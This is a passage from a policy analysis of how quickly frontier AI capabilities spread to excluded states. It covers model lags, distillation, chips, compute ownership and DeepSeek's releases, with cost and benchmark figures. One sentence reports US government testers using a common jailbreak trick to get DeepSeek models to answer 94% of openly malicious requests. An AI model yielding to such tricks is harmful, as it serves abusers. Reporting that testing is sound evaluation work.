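China's seven-month lag is more than double the three months that the institute found for open-weight models over much the same period. Part of the difference probably comes from Western open models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for instance, was only 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, and it shortened the open-weight lag but not China's. The two estimates may also use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

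The two measures are now nearly the same because Chinese companies publish the best open models. Anything that slows those companies also slows the supply of models to everyone who downloads from them. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. It cited tighter US rules on rented chips and the leading companies' efforts to prevent distillation. This is a journalist's projection, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag the same month doesn't fit it well, though Moonshot may have trained that model before the rules changed.

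### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose open models are always exactly six months behind the frontier. If the frontier gains 10 points a year on some index, the gap is 5 points. At 20 points a year the gap is 10 points, and at 40 it is 20. The lag is still six months, but the open models are now much worse than the frontier models. If a treaty stopped the frontier and the open models kept improving, the gap would close within six months.

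The Lyptus figures show the same thing in hours of work. The researchers found that the length of the hacking tasks a model can manage, measured by the time a human would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models also lag by 5.7 months, so they can manage tasks about half as long. When closed models manage three-hour tasks, open ones manage tasks of an hour and a half. After another 5.7 months the figures would be six hours and three, so the ratio would be the same but the difference in hours would have doubled. Whether open models have fallen further behind depends on which of the two matters for the purpose at hand.

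The highest score in Epoch AI's table rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in late April 2026, which is about 13 points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months. Epoch AI's 2026 averages, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, would together imply that the frontier gains 24 points a year, which the table doesn't support.

The lenient rule for catching up explains some of this, and the jumps explain much of the rest. Suppose that the frontier stands at 150 until the end of April and jumps to 158 on 1 May, while the best open model stays at 150. If nobody releases anything better, the lag is one month on 1 June and four months on 1 September, but the gap is 8 points on both dates. The gap includes the whole jump from the first day, while the lag leaves out the months that the leaders needed to prepare it.

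The measured gap also depends on the index. On the one Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, 8% below Claude Fable 5.2's 368. On another index from the same firm, Tom's Hardware reports scores of 47 and 65 for the same two models, a gap of 28%.

Two official assessments of GLM-5.2 can both be right, because a model only months behind a fast-moving frontier can still be far less capable. AISI put it four to seven months behind on hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

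### What the record implies for a ten-year sunset

If the pattern of the past four years lasted for ten more, an excluded state that only downloaded models would be less than a year behind on most measures when the sunset arrived. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, a lag of 4 to 10 months equals 0.2 to 0.5 units on their scale, while a state that kept training its own models on a fixed amount of compute would be three units behind. In the earlier formula, D would be close to A for anything a downloaded model can do, so the promise would add little.

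The record covers less than four years, though, and throughout it followers published their weights and leaders sold access to their best models, or to something close to them. A company can stop doing either at any time. Selling access gives followers models to distil and to compare their own models against. If leaders kept their best models to themselves, followers would probably take longer to catch up, and outsiders could no longer measure the lag.

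If the followers stopped publishing, the state would keep the models it already had, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. But its lag would grow by a year every year. Suppose publication stopped three years into a ten-year agreement, when open models were six months behind. On the sunset date the state would be seven and a half years behind. That might not matter much if a treaty had held the frontier nearly still. But if the restrictions were export controls that let the incumbents keep advancing at today's pace, the gap would be about four times the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though that pace probably couldn't last that long.

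The record also doesn't show what open-weight companies would do under a treaty that bound their governments. In December 2026 the best open model came from China, and the best American one came from Amazon. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would cover both companies, so a state excluded from it would depend on those two governments for free models while trying to judge their promise.

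## Which inputs to advanced AI spread, and which stay concentrated?

An excluded state that doesn't want to depend on other countries' free models could try to build its own. It would need methods, skilled people, data, chips, data centres, electricity and money. Most of the information it needs reaches other countries within months, and governments struggle to stop that. A few companies control the most important physical inputs, the chips and the machines that make them, and a few governments can forbid those companies to sell them.

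Electricity and some know-how don't fit this division. The know-how stays inside the companies that developed it, even though it is information. Electricity is physical, but any country can build power stations, and China is building them faster than the United States.

### Methods, know-how and skilled people

Published methods spread fastest, since anyone can read a paper on the day it appears, but repeating the work takes longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a rival within seven months, using about half as much training compute. The rival scored about 80% on proteins from a standard competition, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

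The most valuable methods are often unpublished. This know-how includes which data to use, which settings work and which ideas have failed. It spreads when researchers change employers or talk to friends elsewhere, or when a rival works it out from the finished product. Several laboratories had reasoning models of their own within months of OpenAI's o1, partly because they knew from o1 that the idea worked.

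Epoch AI asked whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them, which is roughly the position of many Chinese companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A new method lets a laboratory with less compute catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than the leaders.

The largest advances in AI methods have needed a lot of compute, as the University of Chicago team found, and Epoch AI points out that many of them, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. A poorer laboratory might still invent better methods faster, because it has to economise.

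Followers benefit from copying the leaders' methods, but the leaders also copy from followers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. This effect is small compared with a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that learned a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

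Skilled people can move quickly, but they tend to move towards money. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference. But most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A small excluded state could train good researchers and then lose them to the United States or China.

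Followers can get part of the training data they need from the public internet, whose text is available to nearly everybody. The leaders have almost exhausted that text and now pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by organising this work. Nobody has a monopoly on experts, so an excluded state could hire its own, but this is slow and expensive, and asking a stronger model for the answers is much cheaper.

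### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a stronger model (the teacher) into its own (the student) goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects a large set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or requests for computer code.
2. It sends them to the teacher, often through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's working are the most useful.
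3. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when it gets the same tasks.
5. It usually lets the student practise on further tasks and rewards it for correct results.

Distillation originally also used the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible next word. A rival using a paid service normally gets only the finished text, so it learns less from each answer.

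The method saves compute because the student learns from solutions the teacher has already found, instead of searching for them itself. Leading companies improve their models largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

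Training a model on another model's outputs doesn't take much data. DeepSeek trained small models on 800,000 examples from its own R1 model, or about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Based on Anthropic's allegations, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months.

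A distilled model's size limits what it can learn. R1, which uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition exam. Models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do less well elsewhere than on tests, particularly when they have to recall facts.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

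Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts compute needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The guess relies on a few imperfect comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, beat other models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

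Two estimates suggest that distillation roughly halves America's AI lead over China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the present gap would be almost twice as long if Chinese firms could not distil. Hindustan Times quotes estimates of three to six months for the present gap.

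At a constant rate of progress, closing half of a 16-fold lead is equivalent to a fourfold reduction in compute (4 × 4 = 16), which is within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Institute for Progress used Epoch AI's capability index.

A researcher at the AI company Zyphra thinks these worries are overblown. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that distilled answers mainly help get a model started, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which losing access to American models would not prevent. DeepSeek showed this when it trained one reasoning model without first giving it worked examples. He adds that Western laboratories do much the same thing as distillation when they buy solutions from human experts, and that China has plenty of experts.

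The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zyphra's researcher denies that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without American models, while the others estimate how many months China would lose. A laboratory that had to hire experts and practise for longer would probably reach the same capabilities, but later and at greater cost.

Evidence from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggests that the delay is real. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that they would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass the models it learned from. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that he also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. New defences at the American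 companies may soon provide a better test.

Whether the spread of AI makes a sunset moot depends less on the average lag behind the leaders than on how that lag changes when the leaders stop. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own compute, people and data from what it gets from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. If the leaders slowed down, the American contribution would dwindle, but China's own work would continue. Most excluded states have far fewer resources of their own than China does, so even if they caught up with the leaders after a halt, few could go further.

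Distillation works best for a state with modest aims. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that Chinese companies use it to put selected skills into small models that are cheap to run, including for manufacturing (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). These models don't match the original model's full abilities, but a factory may not need them to.

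### Why finished weights are not enough

A state can copy a model's weights within hours of their release, so the publisher and its government can prevent this only before release. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the country's strongest models. To use the weights, though, a state that copies them needs chips with enough fast memory to hold them all.

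At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip holds 144 gigabytes and probably costs about $20,000, according to Epoch AI. Seven chips could hold the model, and an eighth would provide some extra memory for running it. Chinese developers often use a design in which only a small part of the model is active at any moment, which reduces the arithmetic, but the whole model still has to be in memory. The eight chips would cost about $160,000, which a university could afford.

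Serving a whole country is much harder. As an illustration, if each machine could serve 100 people at once and a million people wanted to use the model at the same time, the country would need 10,000 machines, or 80,000 chips. These would cost $1.6 billion before buildings and electricity, and would take up a quarter of the roughly 320,000 such chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The largest models are also getting bigger. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, and each would need about twice the memory.

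AI agents make the problem worse because each one has to keep a lot of earlier material in memory. Epoch AI calculates how many such jobs a chip can handle at once, assuming each holds 262,000 tokens. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China, supply about 73% of it. Chips can do worse in practice than these calculated figures. A Blackwell system that Epoch AI tested on the open model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted capacity.

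So a state with the weights but few chips can give a frontier-like model to some thousands of officials, scientists and soldiers, but it needs more hardware to give it to the whole economy. D in the earlier formula therefore depends on how many people can use the downloaded model as well as on how good it is.

The state could also rent chips in another country. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, the location of a system doesn't determine who uses it, because many owners sell access remotely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its compute abroad, and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. But the host country, or the country that made the chips, can end the arrangement, as Washington is now trying to do with China.

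### Chips and the machines that make them

Researchers compare chips of different strengths by counting them in *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million, up 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of that total. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

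The United States has most of this compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had gone there and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports 78% for the first half of 2026. The same article puts China's share at 18% by number of chips, which is higher than its share of compute because its chips are weaker.

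Ownership of AI compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, which is lower than the customs-based figure partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute.

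Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and all other countries outside the United States a combined 11%. Most excluded states would be in that last group.

The best chips depend on a supply chain in which several steps have only one or a few suppliers. *Lithography* machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind. ASML sells some older machines to China but not the most advanced ones, and China's own replacements for those probably won't arrive until after 2030. Without them, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market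 in two*, quotes an estimate that 26% of SMIC's comparable chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

Memory is an even tighter limit for now. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which a handful of companies make, mainly in South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

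These controls depend on politics and could loosen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are less powerful than its Blackwell chips, would give China more compute than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029.

China has some leverage because it holds about 90% of the rare earths that chip makers need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that China is still 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. Countries with neither rare earths nor chip factories have no comparable leverage.

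The concentration of chips shows up in the size of training runs. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's figures from October 2026, puts the largest Chinese runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much, according to Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so China is two years behind on this measure, although its models lag by only about seven months. Distillation and good engineering explain some of the difference between the two lags. Grok 4 also probably used its compute inefficiently, and American companies rarely disclose how much they use, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

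The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI found that it accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went on experiments and other development work. If the state with $20 million in the earlier illustration divided its budget the same way, it could spend only about $2 million to $4.5 million on the final run. It could avoid some of the development spending by copying a known training method.

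### Data centres, electricity and capital

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and that its computers use 170 megawatts.

China's strongest input is electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan, who also quotes a forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, written for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that China leads in energy and dominates raw materials, that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and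 cloud infrastructure, and that the two sides are level in AI models. Plentiful electricity lets China run weaker chips that use more power, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

Money crosses borders more easily than chips do, but very few organisations have enough of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most excluded states could not afford a frontier data centre, though one with oil wealth might be able to if a supplier would sell it the chips.

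### Could Chinese chips and scattered sites break the bottleneck?

The counterargument is that Chinese engineers are already working around the shortage. In 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained and run LongCat-2.0, a trillion-parameter model, entirely on 50,000 domestic chips. This matters because, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*, Chinese chips have been good enough to run finished models for some time, but pre-training a large model requires tens of thousands of chips to work together without failing. If Meituan did this, other companies can do it too.

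Rough arithmetic makes the claim look plausible. Suppose each of the 50,000 chips matched Huawei's newest, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic some developers use for training, and the cluster ran at 30% of its peak speed. It would finish a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take over a year. Under these assumptions, domestic chips could be enough to repeat what China has already done, but not to match the largest known American run in a reasonable time.

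Other observers doubt that domestic training has got very far. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, questions whether Meituan's account is technically plausible. Epoch AI guesses in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* that laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, so developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

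Even so, domestic clusters are growing. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to 123,000 H100s and projects that it will triple by the third quarter of 2027. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in the region. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site may not start operating until late 2027 or early 2028.

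China could also spread a single training run over many sites. Training usually needs one large site because the chips constantly exchange results and sit idle when connections are slow. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine the results, so less data has to travel. A faster network between the sites also helps. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese research network that links 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and is repeating a claim from the people behind the network, and the claim doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on it.

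If the claim is right, about 14 sites the size of Horinger could together do the work of Colossus 2, but someone would still have to make the chips for all of them. Decentralised training therefore removes the need for a single enormous building and power supply, and it could make a forbidden training run harder to find. It does not add any compute, so it changes almost nothing for a state with few chips in total.

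The table gives a rough judgement for each input. The speeds are for a determined state that has money but lacks the leaders' chips.

| Input | How fast it spreads | Who can stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Days to read, months to repeat | The authors, before they publish |
| Unpublished know-how | Months, with gaps | The companies that have it |
| Skilled people | Weeks to move, years to train | Employers through pay, governments through visas |
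| Training data | Web text is everywhere already; expert data takes months and money | Data firms and the experts they pay |
| Outputs of stronger models | Immediately, while access lasts | The model's owner |
| Finished weights | Hours after release | The publisher and its government, before release |
| Chips | Slowly, through licences, rental or smuggling | Nvidia, TSMC, the memory makers and the US government |
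| Chip-making equipment | Probably not before 2030 for the most advanced machines | ASML and the Dutch and US governments |
| Data centres | One to two years each | Whoever controls the chips |
| Electricity | Years, but open to any state | The state itself |
| Capital | Quickly, but to few places | Large technology companies and investors |

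## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, published a model that did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. US export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best chips, and it reported training costs far below what most people thought American companies spent. Many commentators concluded that a determined follower could match the leaders whatever chips it had. If they were right, excluded states would have little reason to wait for a sunset. Others replied that DeepSeek's costs were about what anyone should have expected, and that the next step would take many more chips than DeepSeek had.

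### The releases and the reaction

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1 and an experimental version called R1-Zero, which both reason through a problem at length before answering. By the end of May it had released six models with V3's design, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). They included a March update to V3 that improved its coding, a model that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check, and an update to R1. DeepSeek revised V3 twice more that year, with V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Its next generation, V4, was available by April 2026, about sixteen months after V3.

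CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week of R1's release. The largest version of R1 cost 27 times less to use than OpenAI's o1, according to Lawfare, and the smallest versions ran on an ordinary laptop. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's market value fell by $600 billion in one day, which TechSpot calls a record.

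### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model made up largely of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which are active at a time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A router scores 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The router can keep choosing the same few experts while the rest go unused. Developers had usually discouraged this with a penalty during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek adjusted the scores directly, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones after each training step.

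DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The lower precision causes errors that can build up in long sums. On the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used, the errors reached almost 2% in one test, so its engineers moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 additions. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, models trained this way came within 0.25% of models trained with 16-bit numbers on the measure that training tries to reduce.

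Some of the engineering was a response to export controls. Nvidia had made the H800 for China by slowing the links between chips, which particularly slows mixture-of-experts models because the chips running them must constantly pass tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that these exchanges would take about as long as the calculations, so its engineers scheduled the chips to calculate on one batch of data while exchanging results from another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

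To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further by reinforcement learning. As the company explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to each question and a program checks which are right. Training then makes the better answers more likely, according to each answer's score:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

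This method needs questions whose answers a program can check, so it suits mathematics and programming best. R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way without worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition exam for American high-school students. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, and later added training for general helpfulness.

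### What the cost figures cover

V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It calls the cluster its own, so it did not pay this amount in rent. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and tests of methods and data. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress that the excluded work meant hundreds of experiments. Lawfare adds that the figure leaves out buying the chips, building a data centre and hiring staff.

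The training cost of R1 came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek had used 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at the same price. About $202,000 of that went on R1-Zero, $82,000 on R1 itself and $10,000 on preparing examples. This comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a smaller model, using older Nvidia A100 chips.

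CTV News compared the $294,000 cost of training R1 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. This comparison is misleading because the $294,000 covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Altman's figure should be compared with the cost of training V3.

Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The lower end looks plausible. If the final run took as large a share of DeepSeek's research compute as Epoch AI found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total compute for V3 was worth about $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries.

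The highest figure, from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole company. The report estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and that running them cost $944 million. This does not contradict DeepSeek's figure for V3, because the servers are also used for years to run experiments, train other models and answer customers' questions.

A state that wants to repeat V3 would pay somewhere between these figures. It could skip most of the experiments, since DeepSeek published its methods, but it would still need the chips. Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, 2,048 of them would cost about $41 million.

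### The case that restrictions do not hold

R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. It scored 79.8% on a competition math exam, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, and 49.2% on a test of fixing real software, compared with o1's 48.9%. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened, and gave the model away. Even if the full cost was a hundred times the reported cost, some excluded states could afford it. OpenAI's lead in a new kind of AI had lasted months, much less time than the years that proposed agreements would last.

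Export controls may even have helped DeepSeek. According to Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), they may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow chip-to-chip links is a clear example. If a treaty's limits on compute had the same effect, the states it excluded would develop better methods because of those limits.

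Supporters of export controls concede part of this. Allen told Congress there was "some merit" to the claim that the controls had failed. Heim and Huang wrote in the ChinaTalk newsletter in January 2025 that rising efficiency means AI capabilities will inevitably spread, and that controls only buy time.

But R1 did not match o1 on every test. It scored 30.1% on factual recall, compared with o1's 47.0%, and 53.3% on code editing, compared with 61.7%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. Cloutier and colleagues counted 8.5 months for open models to match o1-preview, which would put the catch-up in late May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1.

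The claim that export controls helped DeepSeek is even weaker. The 8-bit arithmetic saves compute on any chip, and DeepSeek might have advanced faster with better chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently thought so. He said the company needed twice as much compute because its methods were weaker and twice as much again because it learned less from the same data, for a total of four times as much. He said its problem was "the embargo on high-end chips" and had never been money.

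### The case that compute still decides

Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, argued in January 2025 that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei guessed that training costs fell fourfold each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a further factor of two, so it would be on trend even if it cost an eighth as much.

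If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, an eightfold fall would give $3.75 million, less than DeepSeek reported for V3. Even if V3 had fully equalled Sonnet, a fourfold fall would give $7.5 million, and V3's reported cost was only a quarter lower. So Amodei's argument holds even without his low opinion of V3, though it depends on what Sonnet cost, which Anthropic has not disclosed exactly. Most of the estimates discussed earlier suggest that costs fall at least as fast as he assumed, which makes V3 look even less exceptional.

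He explained R1 differently. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and companies had spent so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a while anyone with a strong base model could keep up. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. He also guessed that R1 had been very cheap to produce once V3 existed, and the $294,000 cost that DeepSeek disclosed eight months later supports this.

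Most of the chips DeepSeek used had arrived before the rules tightened. Heim and Huang date the first real restrictions to October 2023, when Washington banned the H800, and The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed R1's H800s were delivered earlier. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) also attributes the result to chips bought through gaps in the controls, along with in-house expertise and many small improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

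DeepSeek may have needed a lot of compute to become efficient. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025), Heim and Huang note that the company ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips. They think experiments on such clusters were probably crucial for finding out what worked.

One view is that any efficiency gain DeepSeek publishes also helps the companies with more chips. Sam Winter-Levy said in a Carnegie Endowment interview (2025) that a small amount of compute can produce impressive results, but a large amount can almost certainly produce vastly more. Heim and Huang add that companies use 60% to 80% of their compute to serve customers, so a shortage hurts an AI industry as a whole more than it hurts any single training run.

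Both sides accept that old capabilities spread. They disagree about whether the leaders would use cheaper methods to pull further ahead, which nobody could check in January 2025.

### What has happened since

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's R1, its May update and V3.1 in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model did better on almost all of the 19 benchmarks and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use, so DeepSeek's price advantage had not lasted.

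The tests also showed that DeepSeek's models were easier to abuse than American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A state that relies on a free DeepSeek model takes on that weakness too. The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary boasting of American dominance, but the tests were specific enough for others to dispute the results.

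CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to check that it had set the model up properly. The difference came mainly from tests DeepSeek had not reported, the last three in this table.

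| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Abstract puzzles, partly secret | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, secret | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's overall scale, and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

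V4 Pro's eight-month lag is within the seven to ten months that Amodei estimated for V3. After more than two years of real restrictions, DeepSeek had neither caught up nor clearly fallen further behind. This fits poorly with both the view that R1 had made chips unimportant and the expectation that the controls would leave DeepSeek far behind.

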